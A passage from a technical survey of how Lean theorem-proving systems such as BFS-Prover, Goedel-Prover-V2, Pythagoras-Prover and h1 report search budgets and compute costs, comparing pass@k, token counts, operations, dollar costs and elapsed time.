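Polu and Sutskever established the practice of reporting all three numbers. They compared models using 4 attempts, 32 tactics and 128 expansions, which reduced noise while keeping the amount of compute manageable. Evaluating the largest of their main models took about 1,000 GPU-hours on V100s, or roughly one hour per theorem. For the final test they raised the budget to 32 × 32 × 256, sixteen times as many tactics, and proved 56.22% of the theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier prover. They also published the score at each doubling from 2 to 32 attempts, so readers can compare budgets with the same product.

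Lample and colleagues reported pass@64 for HyperTree Proof Search, meaning 64 searches per problem. Their search differs from best-first search because a tactic can split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. The program selects a whole partial proof tree, expands its open goals together, and scores the tree by multiplying the critic's estimates for those goals. The prover solved 41.0% of miniF2F's test problems, compared with 36.6% for a Lean version of GPT-f. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* lists the budget for HyperTree Proof Search as 64 × 5,000. If the 5,000 refers to expansions, each of which samples several tactics, the prover sampled several times more tactics than that product.

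In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) instead gave their prover, ReProver, one attempt of at most 10 minutes per theorem, and it solved 26.5% of the miniF2F test problems. A time limit accounts for model size, tactic length, the critic and Lean's running time, but it also makes the result depend on the hardware, since a faster machine fits more expansions into 10 minutes. Yang and colleagues said they could not compare their results directly with those of earlier Lean provers, because the data, infrastructure and training differed and nobody could reproduce the older systems with reasonable effort.

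By 2024 researchers were comparing tree search with whole-proof sampling and needed a common unit. Xin, Ren and colleagues counted proofs for whole-proof sampling. For best-first search, they multiplied the number of attempts by the number of tactics per expansion and the number of expansions, a notation they credit to the Llemma paper. For other tree searches, they multiplied the number of attempts by the number of model generations. All three totals approximate the number of calls to the model, but a call may produce one tactic or a complete proof.

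*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *HunyuanProver* then used much larger searches guided by critics. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues) compares those budgets with its own. The table below combines the *BFS-Prover* figures with those from *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*.

| Prover | Published budget per problem | Product | Unit counted | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
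| GPT-f, Lean version | 64 × 8 × 512 | 262,144 | Tactics | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 64 × 5,000 | 320,000 | Generations or expansions | 41.0% |
| ReProver | One search, 10 minutes | – | Time | 26.5% |
| InternLM2-StepProver | 64 × 32 × 100 | 204,800 | Tactics | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search | 32 × 6,400 | 204,800 | Proof endings | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 × 32 × 600 | 4,915,200 | Tactics | 65.9% |
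| HunyuanProver | 600 × 8 × 400 | 1,920,000 | Tactics | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 2,457,600 | Tactics | 70.8% |

Two of these provers reached their highest scores by merging results. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's 63.5% combines 16 searches that used one prompt with 16 that used another. BFS-Prover's headline score of 72.95% combines the proofs found with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1. Xin, Xi and colleagues list the budget for that result only as "accumulative". If each setting had the full 2,048 attempts, the maximum was about 7.4 million tactics per problem, three times the figure in the table. The extra searches solved about five more problems.

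All of these scores are well below the 100% that Mistral now claims for Leanstral 1.5, so the table is mainly useful for understanding how teams counted their work. Researchers are still working on tree search. *Reap* (2026), for example, studies Monte Carlo proof search with a lightweight model.

### Leaderboards grouped by pass@k

In December 2024, a user asked the Lean community's forum for a chart of miniF2F scores (Quinn, 2024, *chart minif2f progress over time*). Jason Rute, a co-author of an early language-model prover for Lean, replied with links to two leaderboards and warned that they grouped results by pass@k. He said that one tree search that calls GPT-4 at every node uses about as much computation as 100 whole-proof attempts by GPT-4, while 100 tree searches with a small neural network use far less than either. Grouping by k puts the small-network searches with the whole-proof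 attempts, but a reader comparing computation would want the whole-proof attempts grouped with the GPT-4 tree search instead.

Rute thought that the DeepSeek papers had a slightly better method, because they approximately counted model calls. That would make his first two cases comparable, but it wouldn't deal properly with the third, where there may be just as many calls but each takes little computation. He also remarked that using a lot of computation seemed to be one way to improve a miniF2F score, and he expected that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, would use a lot if anyone tested it on the benchmark.

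A leaderboard on HyperAI's *Automated Theorem Proving On Minif2F Valid* page has a single column for Pass@64, with six of its ten rows blank. The column lists 58.6% for Evariste, the prover that Lample and colleagues built on HyperTree Proof Search, but that figure isn't a pass@64 score. The 11-point gap between it and GPT-f's 47.3% therefore can't be read as a difference in pass@64.

Lample and colleagues obtained the 58.6% by including miniF2F's validation statements, without proofs, in the prover's training. The prover searched for proofs of those statements, learned from the searches and tried again with an updated model. In their results, Lample and colleagues label the 58.6% a cumulative pass rate, meaning the share of the statements that the prover proved at least once during this process. Another version of Evariste, trained for a week on a different set of statements, scored 47.5%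 at pass@64 on the validation problems, almost the same as GPT-f.

The cumulative rate is a reasonable measure for someone who wants as many proofs as possible from a list of theorems. Every proof is still valid, and the prover had no access to solutions. But earlier searches change the model used in later ones, so the pass@k formulas do not apply. The computing used to solve the problems also has to include training, which took 1,360 processor-days on A100 GPUs. Dividing all of it among the 244 validation problems would add more than five processor-days per problem, although some of the training helped with other theorems too. On the test problems, which the same prover had not seen in training, it scored 41.0% at pass@64.

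### Reading a published budget

The three factors are often enough to check whether a better score came only from more search. BFS-Prover beat HunyuanProver by 2.4 points with a 28% larger budget. Between 64 and 2,048 attempts, BFS-Prover gained about 1.2 points each time the number of attempts doubled. At that rate, cutting its budget to HunyuanProver's 1.92 million tactics would lower its score by about 0.4 points, so the extra search explains little of its lead.

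The comparison with InternLM2.5-StepProver is even clearer. BFS-Prover solved 65.0% of the problems with 64 attempts, or at most 76,800 tactics. InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 65.9% with a tactic limit 64 times as high. Repeated runs of BFS-Prover varied by three or four points, so the 0.9-point gap means little. Differences in tactic length or early stopping would have to be very large to offset the 64-fold difference in tactic limits.

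The table doesn't show why BFS-Prover needed less search, because the provers also had different models and training. BFS-Prover's model went through ten rounds of training on its own proofs, drawing on about 900,000 formal statements, and Wu and colleagues used more than 20,000 processor-days to train theirs. BFS-Prover's result does show that a prover can reach 70.8% without a critic or Monte Carlo search, and Xin, Xi and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that large-scale proving requires them. But BFS-Prover might have done better still with a critic. When Lample and colleagues trained their own Metamath system without one, its pass@8 score on unseen theorems fell from 57.4% to 52.2%.

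Small differences across the table are harder to interpret, partly because the benchmark changed. It was originally in Lean 3, but Xin, Ren and colleagues used a version converted by hand to Lean 4. Newer tactics and a larger library may make some problems easier, and conversion can introduce errors into the statements.

The money and machine time spent on a search are the hardest quantities to work out. If each tactic takes 10 to 50 tokens, BFS-Prover would generate 25 million to 123 million output tokens on a problem that used its full budget. Converting that to money or machine time would also require the number of input tokens, the average number of expansions the searches completed, and the time spent in Lean.

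## Whole-proof sampling and self-correction

Whole-proof samplers are easier to compare than tree searches, because the only difference between a model's pass@32 and its pass@8192 is how many proofs it writes. Several teams have published scores at more than one value of k, which show how much of a score comes from extra attempts.

### How scores rise with attempts

*Pythagoras-Prover* lists miniF2F test scores for four families of provers, three of them from 2025. The scores for those three are the ones their developers published. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, and the last column gives the average gain in percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled.

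| Prover | pass@32 | pass@1024 | Largest k tested | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview 72B | 68.9% | – | 80.7% (8,192) | 1.5 |
| Kimina-Prover 70B | 84.0% | 87.7% | – | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 75.6% | – | 82.0% (8,192) | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B | 82.4% | – | 88.9% (8,192) | 0.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% (8,192) | 0.7, then 0.8 |
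| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% (8,192) | 0.7, then 0.1 |
| Pythagoras-Prover 4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% (2,048) | 0.4, then 1.7 |
| Pythagoras-Prover 32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.0% (2,048) | 0.6, then 0.4 |

Most of these provers gained less than one percentage point each time the number of attempts doubled. DeepSeek's larger model gained 6.5 points from 256 times as many attempts, which cut its share of unsolved problems from 17.6% to 11.1%. If that share kept falling as a power law at the same rate, halving it would take about 12 doublings, or roughly 4,000 times as many attempts.

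The curve for the 32B Goedel model is almost flat at the end. The model solved only one more of the 244 problems when attempts increased from 1,024 to 8,192. Few problems were still within reach by then. When the Pythagoras team compared both sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 with both sizes of their own prover, all four models solved the same 203 problems and failed on the same 22, so their results differed on only 19. The 8B Goedel model started lower and was still gaining 0.8 points per doubling of attempts at the end.

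The 4B Pythagoras model solved five more problems between 32 and 1,024 attempts, then another four between 1,024 and 2,048. A prover would average these gains only if two dozen or more problems each had a success rate of roughly 1 in 4,000 or less. Luck in the last thousand attempts is a likelier explanation.

PutnamBench leaves more room for improvement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 of its 672 problems with 32 attempts per problem and 47 with 1,024, an average gain of five problems per doubling of attempts. The 32B Pythagoras model solved 48 with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048, so its gain per doubling fell from 11 problems to an average of about 7 and then to 5.

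The later proofs also took far more tokens. The Pythagoras model generated 18,742 tokens per attempt on average. At that length, the first 32 attempts at every problem used about 400 million tokens, or 8 million for each problem solved. The last doubling added 1,024 attempts at each of the 584 problems still unsolved, which used about 11 billion tokens and produced five new proofs, or more than 2 billion tokens per proof.

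### What a curve shows that one score does not

A curve of pass@k against k lets a reader convert a difference in score into a difference in attempts. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes further training of a 7B Kimina model, which then scored 70.4% on miniF2F at pass@128, about the same as the original model at pass@1024. The training therefore improved the score about as much as an eightfold increase in attempts, which a reader could not infer from the reported gain of 5.3 points at pass@32 alone.

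A curve can also show that one model's lead over another depends on the sampling budget. At 32 attempts, DeepSeek's 7B model was 6.8 points ahead of Kimina-Prover-Preview, but at 8,192 its lead was only 1.3 points.

How a team runs a test can affect the score more than a large increase in k. The 8B Goedel model's published pass@32 score on miniF2F is 84.6%, but *OProver* reports 79.4% from its own run of the model, with a newer version of Lean and its own settings. That 5.2-point gap is larger than the 3.3 points the model gained from 32 times as many attempts.

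This matters for the most striking comparison in *Pythagoras-Prover*, where the 4B model scores 89.8% at pass@2048 and DeepSeek's 671B model scores 88.9% at pass@8192. The difference is two problems, and the smaller model was two problems behind until the last doubling of its sampling budget, which produced an unusually large gain. *Pythagoras-Prover* also uses a version of miniF2F with several erroneous statements corrected. If DeepSeek's developers used the uncorrected statements, that alone could explain the gap.

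The small model looks much better after accounting for model size. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. DeepSeek's model has 167 times as many parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. LongCat-Flash-Prover, another mixture-of-experts prover, uses about 27 billion of its 560 billion. If DeepSeek's model used the same proportion, it would use about 32 billion, eight times as many as the 4B model.

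If the two models' attempts were equally long, DeepSeek's model could therefore make only about 256 attempts with the computation the small model uses for 2,048. At 0.8 points per doubling, its score at 256 attempts would be about 85%, so the small model would lead by about five points instead of one. If DeepSeek's attempts were half as long, it could make twice as many, but its score would rise by only 0.8 points. To close the gap, its attempts would have to be dozens of times shorter than the small model's.

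A five-point lead is still no larger than the difference between the two test results for Goedel's 8B model. Also, much of the 4B model's training data consisted of proofs generated by a larger model, Goedel-Prover-V2 32B. The comparison does suggest that a small model can match a very large one on miniF2F with much less computation at test time, but a firmer conclusion would require running both models in the same set-up.

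The Pythagoras team also trained a 4B diffusion model, which fills in blocks of text in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. It generated tokens 2.58 times as fast as the ordinary 4B model but scored 63.3% at pass@32, compared with 86.1%. The team multiplied each score by the model's speed and found a 1.89-fold advantage for diffusion, which could matter to someone with a long list of easy theorems. For a fixed set of problems, however, the extra speed would allow about 83 attempts in the time the ordinary model takes to make 32, or 1.4 doublings. Even at five points per doubling, that would close only 7 points of the 23-point gap.

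### What self-correction adds

With self-correction, Goedel-Prover-V2 can revise a rejected proof twice, and the whole sequence of up to three proofs counts as one attempt.

Self-correction helps at any given k. With 32 attempts, it raised the 32B model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4% and its PutnamBench total from 43 problems to 57. But it also made each attempt longer. On PutnamBench, the three rounds averaged 18,368, 21,639 and 23,836 generated tokens, so a full attempt with self-correction took about three and a half times as many tokens as a single proof. Thirty-two such attempts generate about as many tokens as 111 attempts without revision.

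On miniF2F, self-correction seems to have used fewer tokens than sampling more proofs would have. The 32B model's results without revision suggest that it would need about 275 attempts to match the 90.4% it reached with revision. If its proofs were about as long as on PutnamBench, revision saved more than half the tokens. This estimate assumes that accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling between 32 and 1,024 attempts, and it depends on a difference of only two or three problems.

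On PutnamBench, self-correction shows no sign of a saving over more restarts. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers published no score there at a larger k without self-correction, but the Pythagoras curve gives a rough idea of what more restarts would do. Pythagoras would solve about 17 more problems with 111 restarts than with 32, while Goedel-Prover-V2 gained 14 from revision.

If the first proof rests on a bad idea, a model revising it may keep repairing it instead of looking for a better one. Restarting avoids this problem. The Pythagoras team illustrates it with a 1966 Putnam problem about the sequence of positive whole numbers that aren't squares (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, ...). The theorem says that the nth term is n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest whole number. Goedel-Prover-V2's first proof had gaps at the steps about rounding. Its revision checked the cases up to n = 16 separately,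 then tried to prove that larger values of n lead to a contradiction. Larger values don't lead to a contradiction, so that argument couldn't be repaired. Restart sampling found a valid proof. The team chose this example to make the point, so it doesn't show how often revision gets stuck.

### Measuring effective decoding compute

Token counts treat every token as equally expensive. In fact a language model refers back to all the earlier text whenever it generates a token, through a mechanism called attention, so tokens late in a long text cost more. The Pythagoras team accounts for this with a measure they call effective token complexity. If a model reads m tokens and then writes a tokens, the first new token involves m + 1 comparisons and the last involves m + a. The total is

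ma + a(a + 1)/2

For a Pythagoras restart, m is 285 and a is 18,742, which gives 181 million. The three rounds of a Goedel attempt come to 174, 404 and 482 million, a total of 1.06 billion. An attempt with self-correction is therefore equivalent to 5.9 restarts by this measure, but only 3.4 by generated tokens.

| PutnamBench run | Generated tokens per problem | Effective token complexity | Solved |
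|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correction, pass@184 | 11.7 million | 195 billion | 86 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, restarts, pass@1024 | 19.2 million | 185 billion | 88 |

The team concludes that restarts match or beat self-correction while using slightly less computation. That conclusion depends on a measure that leaves out most of the computation, which comes from passing every token through the model's weights and is the same per token however long the text is. The restarts generated 63% more tokens, so they use less computation overall only if passing a token through the weights takes less than about 1,300 of the comparisons that the measure counts. For a 32B model, it normally takes the equivalent of tens of thousands. At 30,000, the restarts would have taken between 20% and 40% more computation, depending on whether the total includes the text the model reads before writing.

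The team supports the measure with a more general argument that generating k separate texts takes only 1/k as much attention computation as generating one text k times as long. But Goedel-Prover-V2 starts each revision with about 8,000 tokens of context, leaving out most of what it generated before, rather than writing one long text. Writing three rounds as one continuous text would have taken about twice as much attention computation as the rounds it ran.

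The developers acknowledge that their measure is a worst-case proxy rather than a count of operations, and that it ignores model size and the ways real systems reduce computation. They published the average token counts, so readers can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

By either measure the two provers are close. At the low end, Pythagoras solved 59 problems with 64 restarts, while Goedel solved 57 with 32 self-corrected attempts and generated 70% more tokens. At the high end, Goedel's 184 attempts used as many tokens as about 627 Pythagoras restarts. Interpolating between the published Pythagoras scores gives about 83 problems at that point, compared with Goedel's 86. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of self-correction, because the models also differ. With 32 attempts and no self-correction, Pythagoras solved 48 problems and Goedel solved 43.

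### Long chains or many chains

*OProver* provides a better test because it compares different ways of using the same model. An OProver attempt is a chain of up to R proofs. In each round, the model receives the statement, some similar verified proofs, its last proof and Lean's output for that proof. Running k chains of R rounds allows B = R × k proofs per problem. For each B, the developers tried several combinations of R and k and reported the best score.

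As B rose from 8 to 256, the 32B model's best score rose from 87.5% to 92.8% on miniF2F and from 6.4% to 11.3% on PutnamBench, or about one point per doubling of B on each benchmark. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook theorems, the first doubling added 2.1 points and the last added only 0.9.

On four of the five benchmarks, the longest chains tested, with 16 rounds, worked best at medium and large budgets. The exception was PutnamBench, where, with 256 proofs per problem, 32 chains of 8 rounds solved 11.3% of problems and 16 chains of 16 rounds solved 10.7%. The developers explain that when each chain is unlikely to succeed, halving the number of chains loses more than the extra rounds gain. That makes sense, although the difference is only about four problems.

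These results are better evidence for self-correction than the Goedel and Pythagoras scores because both sides of the comparison use the same model and number of proofs. They may not carry over to other models, since OProver's training included 280,000 examples of repairing a rejected proof. The budget counts proofs rather than tokens, so it doesn't reflect the longer inputs in later rounds. The reported scores are probably slightly too high because the developers chose the best combination using the test problems.

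The controlled comparison includes no other provers. OProver's main results do, at pass@32, but its attempts there are much larger. Its miniF2F score of 93.3% is higher than its best score with 256 proofs, so its 32 attempts probably had more than eight rounds each. With only the first round, it scored 88.4% on miniF2F and 7.0% on PutnamBench, or about 47 problems. The 32B Pythagoras model scored 89.8% and solved 48 with the same number of proofs, so OProver's lead over that model appears to come from the later rounds. The developers credit Lean's feedback with most of the improvement, but removing the later rounds also removed most of the proofs, so this test can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more proofs.

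### Pass@32 against refine@32

The evidence is more mixed for models without such training. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them general-purpose, on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX. The miniCTX theorems come with the definitions and lemmas they depend on, as in a real mathematical project. For pass@32, each model wrote 32 independent proofs. For refine@32, it wrote up to 32 proofs in sequence, and each new attempt was given the previous proof and Lean's errors. Each response had a limit of 16,384 tokens.

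On miniF2F, refinement beat independent attempts by 7.7 points on average. On miniCTX it was 1.4 points worse. Individual models varied much more:

| Model | miniF2F | miniCTX |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +8 | +22 |
| Leanstral | +28 | +2 |
| GPT 5.4 | +8 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +6 | −22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +20 | −24 |
| Average of all 14 | +7.7 | −1.4 |

The figures are refine@32 minus pass@32, in percentage points. One problem is worth two points, and each score comes from a single run, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the swings of more than 20 points. Klingner and colleagues suspect that some models lose track of earlier errors when the statements and Lean's messages are long. Technical problems may also have contributed, since the service they used returned an empty answer when Qwen, DeepSeek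 or Nemotron exceeded the token limit.

The two Goedel models probably make refinement look better than it was. Extra attempts help only if they differ. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which describes a system built on Goedel-Prover-V2, reports that Goedel-Prover-V2's developers used model averaging to limit the loss of diversity during training. Yet in this test both Goedel models scored the same at pass@1 as at pass@32. Klingner and colleagues think the temperature setting failed to take effect, in which case the models would have written nearly the same proof 32 times. Without these two models, refinement's average advantage is 7.0 points on miniF2F and −2.8 points on miniCTX.

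Klingner and colleagues conclude that refinement "consistently outperforms" independent attempts across all models, but five of their 14 models did worse with refinement on miniCTX and two did worse on miniF2F. Their results suggest that refinement usually helped on short competition problems and was unpredictable on theorems with a lot of context. The test compared only the two extremes, one chain of 32 proofs and 32 chains of one. OProver's PutnamBench results suggest that a combination may work better, and Klingner and colleagues propose repeating chains of four or eight in future work.

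The two strongest models were also expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 92% on miniF2F and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86% on miniCTX, both with refinement. Average cost was as high as 7.5 cents per attempt, or $2.40 for a problem that used all 32. Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B cost around one cent per attempt, and each did well for its price on one of the two benchmarks. Refinement cost slightly more per attempt because the model had more to read, but a chain could stop at its first accepted proof, while the pass@32 test always meant paying for all 32 proofs.

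### Why papers use 16 or 32 attempts

Early whole-proof results used very different sampling budgets. A miniF2F table in *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists one prover at 61.1% with 128 attempts per problem, another at 64.7% with 25,600, and a third at 60.2% with 102,400. The first did better than the third with far fewer attempts, but the table doesn't show how it would compare with the second given the same number of attempts.

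A conventional k makes such comparisons easier. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use 16 attempts, which they call "the common best practice" for formal benchmarks and describe as a balance between a reasonable budget and the randomness of model output. Most of the papers discussed here use 32. Klingner and colleagues chose it for a similar reason and add that few users would sample hundreds of proofs, especially from an expensive model. Once several teams have published pass@32, other teams have another reason to report it, since they can compare their provers with the earlier ones without rerunning them.

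A fixed k prevents a team from raising its score by making more attempts, but each attempt can still grow. At pass@32, Pythagoras-Prover writes 32 proofs per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction writes up to 96, and OProver probably writes more than 256. A convention based on k also favours provers that do well with few attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction leads Pythagoras-Prover on miniF2F by 0.6 points at 32 attempts, but they are level at 1,024.

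A budget of 16 attempts can be counted in different ways. If an attempt ends in a timeout, a memory failure or a service error, Zhang and colleagues run it again without counting it. Klingner and colleagues classify failed service calls and Lean timeouts as model errors. Rerunning is reasonable when a server breaks down, but a proof can also time out because it requires too much computation in Lean, and rerunning it then gives the model an extra attempt.

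## Reporting cost in tokens, operations, dollars and hours

The number of attempts is a poor guide to how much work an agent did, so some authors count model calls, tokens, arithmetic operations, money or time instead. Each unit leaves something out, and which of two provers appears to have done more work can depend on the unit.

### Attempts of very different sizes

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that begins with a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas that lead up to the theorem. Agents with access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool try to prove all the lemmas in parallel. If any lemmas remain unproved, a model rewrites the blueprint, for example by splitting a hard lemma into easier ones, and the agents try again. The prover solved 200 PutnamBench problems with the first blueprint alone and 508 by the sixteenth and last revision. Both totals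 are pass@1 scores because they come from one attempt per problem.

Chung and colleagues compare Goedel-Architect's score of 75.6% with the 54.7% of AxProverBase, a simpler agent which can work for up to 50 rounds per attempt, and describe the two as having "the same single-sample budget". By their own cost table, AxProverBase cost $12.60 per problem, 29 times as much as Goedel-Architect at $0.44. Their description of the budgets as the same therefore leaves out Goedel-Architect's cost advantage.

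Provers that do similar work can also have very different pass@k labels. In Tsoukalas's forum thread announcing PutnamBench, Jason Rute pointed out in January 2026 that some teams count independent runs, even when one run makes thousands of model calls. As a result, Hilbert and Aleph Prover had very different values of k on the leaderboard, although both break theorems into parts, call commercial models and have similar computing budgets. Another user, Thomas Zhu, guessed that the label "pass@64*1000" meant up to 64 runs with up to 1,000 calls each.

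Counting the rounds in an attempt is a useful measure of compute only if the rounds use similar numbers of tokens. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates after 8, 16 and 32 rounds of revision, which is more informative than pass@1. But after a failed proof, its prover can write five search queries and add the lemmas it finds to the next prompt. A round with search therefore uses more tokens than a round of the plain prover it is compared with.

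*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) compares models given one sample, 32 samples, or up to 16 rounds of self-correction on 1,000 unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, and reports all three budgets in one table. Overall, the self-correcting provers did better than the models with 32 independent samples, so their advantage did not come from writing more proofs. Token counts are needed to tell whether they used less computation, because in each round the model also has to read the errors from the previous one.

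### Model calls and tokens

Moalla and colleagues ran AxProverBase and h1 with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems, with a limit of $20 per problem. The table shows averages for the 51 problems that only h1 solved. The costs in the last row follow from the token counts and the paper's prices per million tokens, which are $0.50 for new input, $0.05 for cached input and $3 for output.

| Average per problem | AxProverBase | h1 |
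|---|---|---|
| Calls to the proving model | 287 | 275 |
| Input tokens | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share of input from cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Output tokens | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| All tokens | 10.2 million | 23.8 million |
| Cost | $20.03 | $5.25 |

The two provers made almost the same number of calls to the proving model. h1 used more than twice as many tokens in total, but AxProverBase generated almost ten times as many output tokens and cost nearly four times as much. AxProverBase used up its limit on these problems because it failed to solve them, so this selection of problems exaggerates its cost. Over all 100 problems, the average cost was $17.39 for AxProverBase and $9.00 for h1.

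An author who reports calls also has to decide which ones to count. On these problems, AxProverBase made about 264 further calls per problem to extract lessons from failed proofs, while h1 made about six. With those included, AxProverBase made about twice as many calls. Calls also vary in length, which Rute notes matters more now that reasoning models write longer outputs.

h1 used more tokens than AxProverBase but cost less because of caching. AxProverBase writes a complete new proof in each round, so most of its cost is for output. h1 makes small edits within one long conversation, which the model processes again at every step. The provider stores its earlier processing of the text and charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. Without this discount, h1 would have cost about $13.45 per problem. Adding all the tokens together therefore makes h1 look far more expensive than it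 was, and counting only output tokens leaves out almost two thirds of its cost.

Even separate counts of each type of token don't account for the size of the model.

### Arithmetic operations

Counting arithmetic operations would measure computation more directly. A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, plus the attention computation that *Pythagoras-Prover* tries to capture with effective token complexity. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Goedel-Architect's pass@1 run, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so a million tokens take about 2.6 × 10^16 operations. A million tokens take about 6.4 × 10^16 operations with the much smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 32B, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

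Moalla and colleagues would have preferred to compare operations, but companies rarely disclose enough about their closed models for anyone to count the operations. Most of the highest PutnamBench scores come from provers that use such models. An operation count also treats reading and writing alike, although writing occupies the hardware for longer because a model can read many tokens at once but normally writes them one at a time. The count excludes Lean, which runs on ordinary processors. Even with an open model, an author can make the total look smaller by leaving out the operations used for attention, for reading text, or for a second model that only ranks partial proofs.

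### Money at stated prices

Converting tokens to dollars puts different models and types of token on one scale. In the h1 paper, Moalla and colleagues did this by multiplying the recorded tokens by a fixed price list, so most of their dollar figures are not what the experiments cost Meta, where the work was done. Part of the price list appears below, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
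|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 200,000 input tokens | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |

Money is a rough proxy for computation, because a price also reflects the provider's profit or loss. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same prices, but outsiders can't tell whether they use the same amount of computation. Prices can also change while the prover stays the same. Moalla and colleagues took most of their prices from a list consulted in September 2026 but kept GPT-5.6 Sol at its July launch rates. If authors publish token counts by type, anyone can recalculate the cost at other prices.

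Reported costs are also hard to check without the prices used to calculate them. *MerLean-Prover* puts the per-token price of Claude Haiku 4.5 at a fifteenth of that of Claude Opus 4.7, while Moalla and colleagues' price list puts it at a fifth. This may only be a slip in the text. But if the MerLean-Prover developers calculated their Opus costs at three times the listed rate, their average of $118.35 per solved problem would fall to about $39 at the listed rate.

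A model with a lower price per token can cost more in total. On one FormalQualBench problem, MerLean-Prover cost $13.53 with Opus and $26.24 with Haiku. The plan needed nine statements with Haiku and three with Opus, and the extra tokens outweighed Haiku's lower price.

Teams that run a model on their own hardware have no provider's bill to report. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash this way and had no record of how much input came from a cache. They assumed that the system reused the opening text of a prompt whenever it was unchanged, which accounted for 92% of all input. At that rate, the average input token costs about a tenth of the uncached price, so their estimate of $1.08 per PutnamBench problem depends heavily on the assumption. They compare it with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect but note that the prices and cache use behind that figure are unspecified.

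A dollar figure may also omit parts of a system. The h1 costs cover model tokens but not the processors that run Lean. The published costs for the full version of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus exclude AlphaProof, a separate prover that the system calls.

### Hours

Elapsed time covers everything a user has to wait for, including Lean, but a faster run can cost much more. On one FormalQualBench problem, *MerLean-Prover* reports 61 minutes and $62.16 for its own system, and 94 minutes and $15.70 for OpenGauss. The developers explain that their prover rereads a great deal of cached text, which the provider processes quickly but still bills for. Time can also change while cost barely does. When Moalla and colleagues let h1 take 200 steps instead of 50 between summaries, its total time on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad fell from 285 to 160 minutes, while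 the cost per problem fell only from $8.33 to $8.07.

Running agents in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the work. If ten agents each spend an hour on a different lemma, the user waits one hour but pays for ten, so reporting only the elapsed time leaves out nine hours of work. Teams also measure time differently. Humanfia's published time for the same olympiad problems includes only calls to the model and excludes the time spent in Lean.

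A time limit also makes the score depend partly on chance. MerLean-Prover's developers ran it eight times on one FormalQualBench theorem, and it found a proof every time, taking between 3.27 and 4.40 hours. Under the benchmark's four-hour limit, at least one of those runs would have counted as a failure. A separate run on the same theorem took 17 hours.

### Solves and average cost at a cap

To show how an agent's score rises with its budget, Moalla and colleagues report results at a range of cost caps. For each problem i, they define a_i as the amount spent when the validator first accepts a proof, which is infinite if it never does. The total spent on the problem is c_i. For a cap of B dollars per problem,

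solves = the number of problems with a_i ≤ B

average cost = the mean of min(c_i, B) over all problems

Suppose a prover solves one problem after spending $2 and another after $30, and spends $100 on a third without solving it. With a cap of $10 per problem, it solves one problem at an average cost of (2 + 10 + 10)/3 = $7.33 per problem. With a cap of $50, it solves two at an average of (2 + 30 + 50)/3 = $27.33. Raising the cap to $100 increases the average to $44 without solving the third.

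One run at the highest limit also gives the result for every lower limit, as long as the agent does not adapt to its limit. An agent told it has $100 might start with a slow, careful plan, so its progress at $10 would understate what it could do with a $10 limit. This is less of a concern for h1, since its instructions to the model describe compute as "effectively unlimited".

A run can also end below the cap without a proof, for instance if Lean keeps timing out. Such a run adds little to the average, so a prover that crashes early can appear to use fewer resources than one that keeps searching.

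A reported dollar figure can be either the amount spent or a cap on spending. The h1 paper compares h1 with Numina-Lean-Agent, a system built on a general coding agent, on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Both solved all 12. h1's tokens cost $565, while the $1,800 given for Numina is the most its operators allowed it to spend, so the comparison doesn't show that h1 was cheaper.

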